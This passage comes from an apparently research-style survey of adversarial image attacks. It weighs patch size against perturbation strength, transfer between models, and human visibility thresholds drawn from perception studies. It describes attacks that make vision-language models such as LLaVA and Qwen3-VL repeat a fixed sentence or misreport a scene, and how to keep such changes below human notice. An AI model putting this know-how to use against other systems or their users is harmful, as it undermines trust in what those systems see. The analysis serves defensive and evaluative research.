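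In these experiments, the change needed in a small area grew faster than the area shrank, so the formula ε × *d*/*k* is better read as a minimum when the pixels matter equally.

### When some pixels count for more

The obvious objection is that pixels do not matter equally. If the gradients inside a region are on average *r* times as large as those in the whole image, the formula becomes

ε′ = ε × *d*/(*k* × *r*).

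With *r* = 3, the 40 by 40 block that needed 125 levels would need only 42. An attacker who can find such a region could succeed with a small patch or a fairly faint one.

Karmon's 2018 patches, which covered only about 2% of the pixels, seem to support this objection, but they could also have succeeded if the gradients were equal across the image. A patch of 42 by 42 pixels covers about one fifty-first of a 299 by 299 photograph. If its pixels have room to change by 127.5 levels on average, the patch can match the effect of changing the whole image by about 2.5 levels. Goodfellow and colleagues had needed a change of only about one level to make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different classifiers, but it suggests that a 2% patch could succeed because those classifiers were very easy to fool, whether or not the patch was in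 a special place.

Fu and colleagues tested placement more directly by choosing one tile in different ways and changing it freely. On ResNet-50, accuracy fell to 31.6% with a random tile and to 24.0% with the tile that had the largest gradients. On DeiT-S, it fell to 7.4% with a random tile and to 6.3% with the tile that received the most attention from the others. These choices strengthened the attack modestly, but choosing the tile with the largest gradients weakened it on DeiT-S, leaving 11.7% accuracy. Gradients measured on the untouched photograph are evidently a poor guide to the effect of replacing a whole tile.

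The type of model made a bigger difference than the placement. When Fu and colleagues changed the whole image by up to 0.001 of the colour range (a quarter of a level, finer than an ordinary image file can store), DeiT-S, a transformer, kept 54% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 35%. When they changed one well-chosen tile freely, DeiT-S did worse than ResNet-50, keeping 6% accuracy compared with 24%. A plausible reason is that attention lets a single tile influence how the transformer processes all the others.

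Training can also change the tradeoff between an attack's area and its amplitude. Fu and colleagues retrained a smaller transformer, DeiT-Ti, on images with faint perturbations. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to 42% under a whole-image attack at 2/255, but only from 4% to 22% under an attack on a single tile. The retraining helped less against patches than against faint changes, so area and amplitude don't trade off at one fixed rate.

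These results are from 2022 classifiers. Later vision-language models often use a vision transformer as their encoder. LLaVA, which Bailey and colleagues attacked, is one of them, yet a 40 by 40 patch failed against it. However, Williams and Li's *CamoPatch* (2023) used patches of the same size to reduce the accuracy of six classifiers to between 3% and 13%. The attack used no gradients, only the probabilities that each classifier returned.

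The difference comes mainly from what each paper counted as success. Williams and Li made a new patch for each photograph, searched for a good location, and needed only a wrong label. Bailey and colleagues needed one patch that made the model reply to any question with an exact sentence. A patch large enough for one goal may be too small for another.

Williams and Li also looked for the smallest change that would still fool the classifier. On ResNet-50, their patches differed from the part of the photograph they covered by 0.08 on their measure of distance, compared with 0.67 for another method with the same patch size. The other method's patches also left the classifier slightly more accurate. So a patch that replaces pixels freely can change them much more than it has to. On two classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, Williams and Li's patches had to differ nearly twice as much,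 by about 0.15.

Attacks that change scattered pixels give the clearest evidence that gradients are uneven. Fu and colleagues let an attacker change 0.5% of the pixels, about as many as one tile contains, by any amount. ResNet-50 kept 24% accuracy when those pixels all had to be in one tile, but only 0.16% when the attacker could choose them from anywhere in the image. Wang and colleagues report that BruSLe, an earlier attack that changes scattered pixels by any amount, fooled ResNet-50 in 98% of attempts by changing 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the image. If all pixels mattered equally, changing 50 of them could have no more effect than changing every pixel in the image by about an eighth of a level.

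Some pixels matter much more than others, but on ResNet-50 the attacker gains most by picking these influential pixels from all over the image. A compact block contains only a few of them, along with many neighbours that matter less. So the objection is stronger against the linear estimate for scattered pixels than against the estimate for patches.

### How little amplitude recent attacks need

All of these calculations start from the change an attacker needs when altering the whole image, and recent work has lowered it for some tasks. Earlier, Bailey and colleagues made LLaVA repeat a sentence at 4/255. Making a model consistently describe a different scene is harder, because the attacker must remove the old content as well as add the new. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) studied this task in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, using Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with full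 access to its weights.

The language model receives one list of numbers, called a token, for each region of a picture. Zhang and colleagues altered one photograph so that each of its tokens moved towards the token at the same position in another photograph. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the new object, confirmed it was present and denied that the old one was.

| ε | New object reported present | Complete replacement |
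|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |

These figures come from 469 pairs of photographs. The older model Qwen2.5-VL gave similar results, with complete replacement in 33.0% of pairs at 4/255. The success rate at 4/255 would more than double if it included every picture in which the model reported the new object. In many of the remaining cases, the model described a single scene that mixed objects from both photographs.

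A larger ε may not help if the method doesn't suit the task. Zhang and colleagues also tried optimising the image for a particular written answer, which is closer to what Bailey and colleagues had done. The rate of complete replacement stayed at around 24% as ε rose from 4/255 to 16/255, while the rate for their own method rose from 38% to 72%. The written-answer method did well on the question used in training, but it didn't optimise the image to hide the original object from the model.

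On video, Zhang and colleagues achieved complete replacement in 35.9% of 128 pairs at only 1/255. The linear estimate suggests this may be because a video gives the attacker more values to change. However, the clips and photographs came from different collections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of pixels.

These images only had to fool the model they were made for, and they did not have to survive compression or resizing. The figures are therefore the smallest amplitudes that an attacker with full access needs, and a practical attack would probably need larger ones.

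The choice of method also matters when the attacker lacks access to the target. In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples on one image classifier and tested them on that classifier and seven others. Researchers usually compare such attacks at the same ε. At 16/255, average success rates ranged from 32% to 96%. They also measured the ε that some of the attacks needed to reach a success rate of about 50%. MI-FGSM, an established method that keeps a running average of past gradients, needed 22/255. MDCSMEF, which averages gradients over many points around the current image, needed 6/255.

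In the linear estimate, a factor of 22/6 in the size of the change is equivalent to the difference between altering the whole image and altering 27% of it. In theory, an attacker who switches to a better method could therefore alter a considerably smaller area without making stronger changes. A statement such as "this model can be fooled at 6/255" thus describes the attack as well as the model.

The linear formula helps to explain why methods differ so much. An attacker who uses another model's gradients will push some values in the wrong direction. If all gradients are the same size and the attacker is right about a share *a* of them, the total falls from ε × *m* × *d* to

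ε × *m* × *d* × (2*a* − 1).

An attacker who is right about 60% of the values gets a fifth of the full effect, and so needs five times the change to compensate. Wang and colleagues include a similar factor in their analysis, and their experiments show how much it can matter. An attack called DeCoWA fooled ResNet-50 in 94.9% of attempts when it used that model's own gradients. The same attack succeeded in 8.0% of attempts when it used another classifier's gradients and a limit of 4/255.

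A smaller area and imperfect gradients each multiply the change required. Confining a change of 4 levels out of 255 to a 60 by 60 block raises it to 56 levels. If using gradients from the wrong model required a change five times larger, it would rise to 280, more than any pixel can change. Bailey and colleagues had trouble transferring an attack between models even without confining it to a patch. They trained a single image to make two vision-language models produce the fixed sentence. It succeeded in 99.8% of attempts on one and 80.6% on the other, but never on a third model that wasn't used in training.

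## What makes a change to an image visible

An attacker who confines a change to a small block has to make it stronger, but a stronger change isn't always easier to see. The same noise can be obvious in a clear sky and invisible in gravel. Viewers also spot a change much more easily when they can compare the altered image with the original than when they see the altered image alone.

### Three ways to notice a change

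Someone who has both the original and the altered image may be able to tell them apart. With only the altered image, they may notice something odd, such as a smudge or a strange colour. People who notice something odd may not recognise it as an attack, which requires knowing that images can be altered to fool machines.

An image can pass one of these tests and fail another. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reproduces a small photograph of a horse that a classifier labelled a truck after researchers had shifted and rotated it slightly. A person who sees both versions can tell that the horse has moved, but the altered version alone looks like an ordinary photograph of a horse. Anyone can see the sticker that Brown and colleagues laid beside a banana, and many people would find its pattern odd, but someone who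 had never heard of adversarial patches would probably take it for decoration.

A side-by-side comparison with the original is the hardest of these tests for an attacker to pass, because people who can't tell the two images apart can't find the alteration odd. The thresholds in this section come from careful comparisons in good viewing conditions, so a casual viewer will often miss changes that exceed them.

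### The just noticeable difference

The just noticeable difference is the smallest change in brightness or colour that an observer reliably detects in a given setting. To measure it, researchers have to decide what "reliably" means. In *Learning to Observe*, Dolhasz, Harvey and Williams (2019) showed 120 people pairs of photographs for five seconds at a time. Each pair contained an original and a copy in which the researchers had made an object lighter or darker, and participants had to pick the original.

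Someone who sees no difference will still be right half the time by guessing. Dolhasz and colleagues therefore set the threshold at 75% correct, halfway between guessing and a perfect score. If people either see the change or guess, a score of 75% means they see it in half of the trials. People will therefore still see a change slightly below the threshold some of the time.

### Background brightness

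Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, designed an attack that favours changes people are unlikely to see. They estimated the just noticeable difference *T* from the brightness *B* of the surrounding pixels, both on the scale from 0 to 255:

*T* = 17 × (1 − √(*B*/127)) + 3, if *B* is at most 127

*T* = 3 × (*B* − 127)/128 + 3, if *B* is above 127.

On black, *B* is 0, so the square root is 0 and the threshold is 17 + 3 = 20 levels. At mid-grey, *B* is 127, so the bracket is 0 and the threshold is 3. On white, *B* is 255, so the threshold is 3 + 3 = 6. The table compares these thresholds with three sizes of change.

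| Background | *B* | Threshold | Change of 4 | Change of 8 | Change of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 20 | Below | Below | Above |
| Dark grey | 64 | 8 | Below | At the threshold | Above |
| Mid-grey | 127 | 3 | Above | Above | Above |
| Light grey | 191 | 4.5 | Below | Above | Above |
| White | 255 | 6 | Below | Above | Above |

A change of 4 levels exceeds the visibility threshold only on backgrounds with a brightness between about 113 and 169. A change of 8 exceeds it on any background brighter than about 63, which includes most of an ordinary daylight photograph. A change of 100 is five times the threshold even on black, where people are least sensitive to changes.

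For the brighter half of the range, the formula closely follows Weber's law, the finding that the smallest visible difference is a roughly constant fraction of the background brightness. A difference of three levels on a background of 127 and a difference of six on a background of 255 are both about 2.4%. People respond to contrast with the immediate surroundings, so the same step in brightness is harder to see on white than on mid-grey. In dark areas, the smallest visible difference is a much larger fraction of the background.

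### Checking the formula

The formula comes from research on image compression. In *A perceptually tuned subband image coder based on the measure of just-noticeable-distortion* (1995), Chou and Li wanted to remove the parts of an image that people would not miss. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024) uses their model to hide watermarks, and its version gives the same thresholds of 20, 3 and 6.

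Two other restatements, *A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation* (Wu, Shi and Lin, 2019) and *Active Image Indexing* (2022), leave out the "+ 3" for dark backgrounds, almost certainly by mistake. Without it, the threshold would fall to nearly zero just below mid-grey and then jump to 3, which would mean people could see the faintest change on one shade of grey but not on the next.

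A demonstration by Wu and colleagues roughly supports the value for black. They brightened the centre of a black square by 5, 15 and 30 levels. Viewers could not see the change of 5 and could hardly see the change of 15, but most easily saw the change of 30. These results fit a threshold of 20, but they also fit 17, the value when the 3 is left out.

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the model, the definition of *B*. Wu and colleagues define it as the average brightness of the area around a pixel, but Liu and colleagues use the brightest value among the pixel and its eight neighbours. The two definitions agree on smooth areas and can differ widely at sharp boundaries. For a single white pixel on black, the brightest value is 255, which gives a threshold of 6. The average of the nine pixels is about 28, which gives a threshold of 12. The figures of 20, 3 and 6 therefore hold for large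 areas of one shade, but a threshold for fine detail depends on the definition of *B*.

### Texture and edges

Busy detail in an image hides changes that would show on a smooth surface, an effect called texture masking. Liu and colleagues demonstrate it by changing blocks of 3 by 3 pixels in a photograph by 100 levels each. The blocks are easy to see in smooth areas and hard to make out in textured ones. Brightness alone can't explain this, because a change of 100 levels is far above the threshold for visibility on any plain background.

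Wu and colleagues describe a simple way to include this effect. They measure the local contrast around each pixel, which at a boundary between two flat areas equals the difference in their brightness, and multiply it by 0.115. The threshold in Chou and Li's model is then the larger of this value and the threshold for brightness. A boundary of 100 levels on a mid-grey background raises the threshold from 3 to 11.5.

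The simple contrast-based model overestimates how much an edge can hide. People are good at seeing damage to a clean outline, so later models lower the estimate along edges. Wu and colleagues also point out that regular patterns hide less than irregular ones. They compare neat diagonal bars with random noise. The bars have more contrast, so the simple model gives them a higher visibility threshold, but people notice changes to them more easily because they can predict how the bars continue. An attacker could therefore hide a change better in leaves or gravel than in a striped shirt.

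In *Visibility of Noise in Natural Images*, Winkler and Süsstrunk measured masking on greyscale photographs. Thirteen observers compared each photograph with a noisy copy and chose the one they thought was noisy, while the researchers adjusted the noise to find the threshold at which it became visible. The threshold was always lowest on plain grey. On the photographs, it depended on the smoothest small area within the noisy region. Each doubling of the variation in brightness in that area raised the threshold by about two thirds, according to their fitted line.

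The observers said they looked for the spots where the noise was easiest to see. An additive perturbation also covers the smoothest parts of the photograph, where a viewer is most likely to see it, whereas an attacker who uses a bounded patch can avoid those parts.

### Fine detail and colour

People see some patterns of noise more easily than others of the same total strength. Winkler and Süsstrunk found that observers detected noise at a lower strength than ordinary random noise when each cycle from light to dark and back was about three to six pixels wide on their screen. Finer noise had to be stronger for observers to detect it. An additive perturbation that changes direction at every pixel is therefore harder to see than broad blotches of the same amplitude.

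These results depend on viewing distance, since the eye responds to the angle a detail covers, not its width in pixels. The observers sat 50 centimetres from a screen where 30 pixels covered one degree of vision. A viewer who leans in or enlarges the picture makes fine noise coarser and may begin to see it.

ε limits the red, green and blue values separately, whereas the thresholds above are for brightness. People are most sensitive to green and least to blue. Liu and colleagues use the standard weights of 0.587 for green, 0.299 for red and 0.114 for blue. A change of 8 levels in all three values changes the brightness by 8, but a change of 8 in green alone changes it by 4.7, and a change of 8 in blue alone by only 0.9. If green rises by 8 while red and blue fall by 8, the brightness rises by just 1.4 levels. So many changes at ε = 8/255 are fainter than they seem when 8 is compared with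 the threshold of 3.

A threshold based on brightness alone can also miss a very obvious change. Suppose an attacker starts with mid-grey, where all three values are 127, then raises red by 100 and lowers green by 51. By these weights, the brightness stays at 127, but the grey turns bright pink. Crafted patches often have strong colours, so a test of whether people notice them has to use colour images.

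### Area and visual search

An attacker who spreads noise of the same strength over a larger area increases its total energy (the sum of the squared changes), but not all of that energy seems to help people see it. Winkler and Süsstrunk tested two sizes of noisy region, one twice as wide as the other. If observers had added up the noise over the whole region, they would have needed the same total energy to detect it at either size, but they needed more for the larger one. The researchers concluded that observers relied on small parts of the picture and that noise elsewhere did not help them detect it.

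Winkler and Süsstrunk estimated the size of these parts by measuring variation in squares of different sizes and checking which size best predicted the thresholds. Squares of about 9 by 9 pixels worked well, and larger ones gave little improvement. This is only indirect evidence about small patches, as they acknowledged when they called for tests with smaller areas of noise. They also faded the noise out to avoid a visible border. A replacement patch usually ends abruptly, so its outline gives the viewer another cue.

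The viewer also has to look in the right place. In visual search experiments, people look for one item among many. They find a red disc among green discs about as quickly when there are fifty discs as when there are five, an effect vision scientists call "pop-out". If the target is a red vertical bar among red horizontal and green vertical bars, no single feature sets it apart, and the search takes longer as the number of bars grows.

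A patch with strong colours and sharp corners should stand out on a plain wall, even if it covers a tiny part of the photograph. The same patch could be hard to find in a shop window full of posters. A faint perturbation doesn't stand out in any one place, but viewers may notice it in any smooth area.

Dolhasz and colleagues marked the region that they might have changed, so participants didn't have to search for it. This was sensible for measuring sensitivity, because otherwise a wrong answer could have meant that the participant had looked elsewhere. But their thresholds therefore don't show whether someone glancing at a photograph will find a small change.

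### Equal distortion, different appearance

Researchers often summarise the size of a change in one number, the *ℓ2 norm*. To compute it, they square the change to every colour value, add up the squares and take the square root. Two changes with the same ℓ2 norm can look very different.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, three per pixel. If an attacker changes each value by 8, the squares of the changes add up to 150,528 × 64, or about 9.63 million. Changing about 963 values by 100 gives the same total, since each of those changes has a square of 10,000. That is 321 pixels, or a block of about 18 by 18. The table rounds the block to 18 by 18 and adds the other common norms.

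| Measure | 8 levels everywhere | 100 levels in an 18 × 18 block |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (ℓ0) | 50,176 | 324 |
| Sum of the changes (ℓ1) | 1,204,224 | 97,200 |
| Sum of squared changes (ℓ2, before the root) | 9,633,792 | 9,720,000 |
| Largest change (ℓ∞) | 8 | 100 |

The two changes are equal in the ℓ2 norm. The block is the smaller change in the ℓ0 and ℓ1 norms, and the larger one in the ℓ∞ norm. None of these norms determines which change a person would notice. The block covers 0.6% of the image, but it would be obvious on a plain background. The change of 8 would look like faint grain if it varied from pixel to pixel, and might disappear in busy areas.

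The same total amount of change can also be more or less visible depending on how it is spread over an image. Wu and colleagues added noise to two copies of a photograph, giving both a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 26.84 decibels. This measure is based on the average squared change, and here it corresponds to a typical change of nearly 12 levels. In one copy the noise was random and easy to see. In the other, they used a model of the just noticeable difference to put more noise where people are less likely to notice it, and the noise was almost invisible.

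### Criticism of ℓp norms

The norms in the table are all *ℓp norms*. They can misjudge visibility because they depend only on the changes, not on the image underneath. If an attacker moves the same noise from the sky to the gravel, every ℓp norm stays the same, even though the noise is harder to see on gravel.

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) pointed out that a change's visibility depends on how many pixels change as well as on the largest change, and suggested that the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm matches visibility better than ℓ∞. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, argued against ℓ2 using pairs of handwritten digits. A digit could be closer to a different digit than to a noisy copy of itself under the ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms. The ℓ∞ norm did not have this problem, because turning one digit into another usually means changing some pixels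 from black to white.

Sharif and colleagues made the criticism more systematic by asking whether a small ℓp distance is necessary or sufficient for two images to look alike. It isn't necessary, because a slight shift or rotation can change nearly every value. In the horse example and another like it, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, some by more than 85% of the full range.

To show that a small distance isn't sufficient, Sharif and colleagues ran three studies with 399 participants in total. Each participant saw images of one kind and chose the label that best described each one. Some saw originals, some saw images altered to fool a model, and others saw images that were about as close to the originals by the same norm but designed to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of correct labels.

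| Size of the change | Images | Original | Altered to fool a model | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0: about 4% to 5% of pixels | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2: 6 | Small photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞: 0.1, or about 25/255 | Small photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The result for digits is the clearest. A member of the team could turn one digit into another by editing about 35 of the 784 pixels, and the participants were confident in their wrong answers. Limiting the number of changed pixels therefore doesn't guarantee that an image keeps its meaning.

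The results for photographs need more caution. The pictures measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and at that size an ℓ2 distance of 6 means a typical change of about 28 levels, several times the 4 to 8 levels in many recent attacks. Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that people might not be fooled at lower limits. Their studies show that a small ℓp distance can't guarantee similarity at the limits they tested, but they don't show that changes of 8 levels mislead people about large photographs.

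The studies also measured whether people could still name the object, but two images can look very different while both clearly show a horse. A score of 89% therefore doesn't show that the changes were invisible. Sharif and colleagues noted that whether an observer could pick out an altered image is a separate question, and recommended further studies with people.

### Perceptual measures

Several measures try to predict similarity better by comparing the contents of the two images. The best known is the *structural similarity index*, or SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images *x* and *y*. appliedAI, a German AI organisation, gives the formula as

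SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)).

Here μ is the average pixel value of an image and σ² is its variance, which measures how widely the values spread. The covariance σₓᵧ measures how much the two images' pixel values vary together, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Researchers usually apply the formula to many small regions and average the results.

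The formula captures texture masking fairly well. Suppose random noise has a standard deviation of 8 levels, and so a variance of 64, and C₂ is about 58.5, its usual value. On a flat area with zero variance, the noise lowers the score to about 0.48. On a textured area with a variance of 1,600, the score falls only to about 0.98.

However, Sharif and colleagues found that the index can score similar-looking images too low and different-looking ones too high. The original and rotated photographs of the horse scored only 0.36, although they look much alike. A portrait scored 0.95 against a version with another actor's face, but only 0.87 against a noisy copy of itself.

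Averaging the score over the whole image can understate how visible a patch is. If the score fell to 0 inside an 18 by 18 block and stayed at 1 elsewhere, the average for a 224 by 224 image would still be about 0.99. A brightly coloured patch that anyone would see could therefore score better than faint noise across the whole image.

Liu and colleagues built their own measure from the thresholds described above. For each changed pixel, they adjust the change for background brightness, divide it by the variation in the surrounding 3 by 3 pixels and weight the three colours. They add up the results across pixels. Sixty participants rated the images made with this measure as closer to the originals than those from two other attacks that change individual pixels. This is some evidence for the measure, but only for very small photographs with a few changed pixels. Because the measure treats each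 pixel separately, it gives no extra weight to changes that together form a conspicuous shape.

Another approach, *learned perceptual image patch similarity* (LPIPS), passes both images through a neural network that classifies images and compares the network's internal responses. Its developers weighted these responses to match human judgements about which of two distorted images looked closer to an original. LPIPS agreed with people more often than SSIM did, but it relies on a classifier, the kind of model that adversarial examples fool.

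appliedAI tested whether this makes LPIPS unreliable for comparing attacks. The researchers made additive perturbations to fool VGG-16, an older classifier, and then added each perturbation to other photographs. Most of these mismatched images did not fool the classifier, although the noise looked similar. When LPIPS itself used VGG-16, it tended to rate the successful adversarial examples as further from their originals than the mismatched images. The difference nearly disappeared when LPIPS used a different network, AlexNet. But it came back with another type of attack, which limits how far brightness can move across the image instead of how much each value can change. appliedAI concluded that researchers still need to ask people which changes they can see.

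## Whether people notice small patches more often

In theory, people should notice a small patch more easily than a faint perturbation that fools the model equally often. An attacker who changes a smaller area has to change it more to get the same effect, and people notice strong local contrast more readily than the same total change spread thinly. A faint perturbation over the whole image can stay below the just noticeable difference.

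The argument applies only when the patch and the perturbation fool the model equally well and the perturbation is faint enough to miss. It would be wrong to conclude that smaller patches are easier to see.

### Equal contrast and equal success

Suppose two plain patches both differ from their background by 50 levels. One measures 20 by 20 pixels and the other 100 by 100. The larger patch is easier to see, because it covers 25 times the area and a viewer is more likely to look at it. At equal contrast, shrinking a patch hides it. (A change to the whole image can be an exception. Brightening an entire photograph by 10 levels leaves no outline, while brightening one block by 10 levels does.)

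A smaller patch becomes easier to see only when the attacker has to raise its contrast to keep it working. By the linear estimate, a change of 4 levels across a 224 by 224 image is equivalent to a change of 56 levels in a 60 by 60 block. On smooth mid-grey, where the threshold is about 3 levels, the whole-image change is just visible and the block is nearly 19 times the threshold. Beside a boundary of 100 levels, texture raises the threshold to about 11.5, which puts the whole-image change well below it, but the block is still almost five times the threshold. Even on black, where the threshold is about 20, the block is nearly three times as strong as it needs to be to be seen.

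The result can reverse for larger regions, where confining the change to part of the image can make it harder to see. A 160 by 160 block covers about half the image and needs a change of only 8 levels. If half of the photograph is mid-grey sky and the other half is gravel, the attacker can put the whole change in the gravel, where 8 levels may be below the threshold. A change of 4 levels everywhere would cross the threshold in the sky.

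With these figures, texture can hide the change only if the region covers at least about 35% of the image, because smaller regions require a change of more than 11.5 levels. The true minimum is probably larger, since in experiments the required change grew faster than the area shrank. Few photographs have strong contrast throughout a third of their area.

| What is equal | Comparison | Easier to see |
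|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Small patch and large patch | Large patch |
| Success | Small patch and faint whole-image perturbation | Small patch |
| Success | Large textured region and faint whole-image perturbation | Possibly the whole-image perturbation |

### Patches and perturbations in the same study

Duan, Ma and colleagues made the most direct comparison on people in *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020). They took 150 photographs and tried to make a classifier mistake each object for a chosen other one, such as a mailbox for an entertainment centre. They made three altered versions of each photograph. The first had a circular replacement patch made by Brown's method, the second had a perturbation with a limit of 16/255, and the third used their own method, AdvCam. AdvCam can change pixels by any amount but pushes them to resemble a chosen style. Here the style came from another photograph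 of the same kind of object, so an altered mailbox would take on the colours and texture of a different mailbox.

The researchers discarded images that failed to fool the classifier. They showed the rest one at a time, in random order, to 130 people recruited online. The participants judged each image they saw as "natural and realistic" or "not natural or realistic", giving 1,953 answers in total.

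| Method | Images left, out of 150 | Called natural |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement patch | 101 | 19.0% |
| Perturbation at 16/255 | 132 | 77.3% |
| AdvCam | 122 | 80.7% |

The difference of 58 percentage points between the patch and the perturbation is far too large to be due to chance. The perturbation also worked on more photographs than the patch, so a weaker attack does not explain why it looked more natural.

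However, Duan and colleagues confined the perturbation to the main object and placed the patch inside the same region. In the terms used here, they compared a replacement patch with a larger bounded patch. They still compared a strong change in a small area with a weaker change in a larger one, but a perturbation that also covered the sky or a plain wall might have looked less natural.

The study also reports no result for untouched photographs, so the 77.3% is not enough to tell how noticeable the perturbation was. If people had called 80% of the untouched photographs natural, the perturbation would have been almost unnoticeable, but if they had called 98% natural, it would have made about a fifth of the images look odd.

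The AdvCam result weakens the argument that large changes must be conspicuous. AdvCam had no limit on pixel changes, yet people called its images natural about as often as those with the faint perturbation. Its 3.4-point lead could be chance, since the reported margins of about 1.5 points are roughly one standard error. But people were judging whether an image looked natural, and a visible stain on a street sign can look natural, so the study is better evidence of whether changes arouse suspicion than of whether people can see them.

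Duan and colleagues also tested the first step of the argument on 2,000 photographs. They varied the size of the altered region from 40 by 40 to 120 by 120 pixels and, separately, the weight the method gave to fooling the classifier over looking natural. Enlarging the region raised the success rate by up to 40%, and increasing the weight raised it by up to 20%. An attacker with a small region can therefore partly make up for the lower success rate by accepting a less natural appearance, but may not make up for all of it.

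The faint perturbation was harder to notice than the patch in image files. But when the researchers printed the altered patterns and photographed them again, one perturbation needed a limit of 128/255 to work and looked as conspicuous as the patch. Another, on a jersey, failed even at that limit.

### Patches in the same place with different contents

Luo, Bai and Zhao (2020), in *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*, found that patches in the same place differed greatly in how easy they were to spot. Amplitude and area therefore don't decide everything. They trained one network to generate a patch and another to tell the patch from its surroundings. The first network gradually learned to make patches that matched the photograph while still fooling a classifier.

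The study compared these patches with Brown's patch and with patches from PS-GAN, an earlier method that also uses a generative network. For each photograph, every patch went in the same place. Participants marked the images in which they detected a synthetic patch, and returned 102 answer sheets.

People also reported patches in 12.15% of untouched photographs. If they reported patches at the same rate whenever they failed to see one, we can estimate how often they really saw a patch:

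(reports − false reports) / (1 − false reports).

For the inconspicuous patch, this gives (0.3696 − 0.1215) / (1 − 0.1215), or about 28%.

| Image | Patch reported | Estimated share seen |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 12.15% | 0% |
| Inconspicuous patch | 36.96% | 28% |
| PS-GAN patch | 89.90% | 89% |
| Brown's patch | 93.63% | 93% |

Whether people notice a patch evidently depends a great deal on how well it matches its surroundings. Dutta and Zhang's 2025 patches, designed to be invisible, follow the same idea. But the patches in this table had different purposes. Luo and colleagues made each inconspicuous patch for one photograph and accepted any wrong label, while Brown's method makes one patch that has to produce a chosen label on many photographs. The inconspicuous patches fooled the classifier they were made for in 99.58% of attempts, but the researchers did not report success rates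 for the other two kinds in the same test. They also did not report the size of the patches or what they told participants.

The study suggests that typical replacement patches are easy to see when people look for them, but that a patch designed for one photograph and an easy goal can go unnoticed by most viewers.

### How faint a perturbation has to be

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) measured how strong a whole-image perturbation can be before people notice it, which neither earlier study did. They recruited 330 people online. Participants first saw an untouched image beside one perturbed at 8/255. They then saw a second pair, with a perturbation of only 1/255, to show them that the task could be hard.

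Each participant judged 50 images of birds, made from ten photographs. Every photograph appeared once untouched and once with each of four perturbations, at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants almost always missed the faintest perturbations. They spotted most of those at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255.

Always answering "perturbed" can't explain the results, although it would have scored well because four in five images were perturbed. Participants almost always missed changes of 1/255, so they must have answered "not perturbed" to nearly all of those images. They are unlikely to have suspected the untouched images much more often.

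The study made detection easier than it would be elsewhere. Participants knew what to look for and saw every bird five times, so they could compare the versions from memory. Still, 8/255 is a standard limit in research on adversarial examples, and the results undermine the claim that perturbations of that size are imperceptible.

Whether this defeats the argument about patches depends on how large a perturbation the attacker needs. Redgrave and Czajka also attacked classifiers trained on the same collection of bird photographs. The table compares an ordinary ResNet50 with one they hardened through friendly adversarial training, a method that trains the model on adversarial examples.

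| ε | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, hardened model | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.7% | 53.2% | |
| 1/255 | 0.2% | 44.0% | Almost none |
| 2/255 | 0.0% | 35.3% | Less than half |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 20.9% | Most |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 5.6% | Over 80% |

An attacker with full access to the ordinary model can make it fail on nearly every photograph with changes that people almost always miss. A small replacement patch would be far easier to see, so the argument works well for this model. The hardened model mislabels almost half of unaltered photographs. The attacker needs changes of between 2/255 and 4/255 to overturn half of its correct answers, and 8/255 to overturn about nine in ten. Most people in the study noticed changes of 4/255 or more. The patch may still be easier to see, but a perturbation strong enough to work reliably is now visible too, so the thresholds no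 longer show which one people notice more often.

*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) similarly warned that reliable attacks on robust older models leave visible artefacts. Harder goals also require larger changes to the image on newer models, as Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar found when they made a vision-language model replace one object with another.

Two studies from 2019 are more favourable to faint perturbations. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 altered images with the originals, side by side. They rated each pair 1 if the images looked the same, 2 if the difference was visible but not annoying, and 3 if it was annoying. The average was below 2 for changes of up to 8 levels and above 2.5 for changes of 16 and 32. An average below 2 is still compatible with most people noticing a change of 8 levels, because the average would be 1.5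 if half the participants saw no difference and the other half saw one that wasn't annoying.

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, used stricter viewing conditions. In a laboratory with controlled lighting, 18 people rated 360 adversarial examples beside their originals. The examples came from 12 photographs, using six whole-image attacks at five strengths each. One attack, DeepFool, looks for the smallest change that will alter the label. The researchers wanted images with every degree of visible damage, but they found DeepFool's strength hard to adjust and its changes often undetectable. This is good evidence that a whole-image perturbation can fool a classifier of that period and remain invisible even beside the original.

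The same study supports the idea that people respond to local contrast. Structural similarity, which compares small regions of two images, correlated at 0.936 with people's ratings. But the study did not vary the altered area, so it can't show whether the measure would rank a small patch correctly against faint noise.

A change that people can't consciously detect may still affect them. In experiments described by Google DeepMind (2024), participants looked at pairs of images and answered questions such as which was more like a sheep. They chose the image altered towards the answer more than half the time, even with changes of at most 2 levels, although they felt their choices were arbitrary.

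### Changing a single pixel

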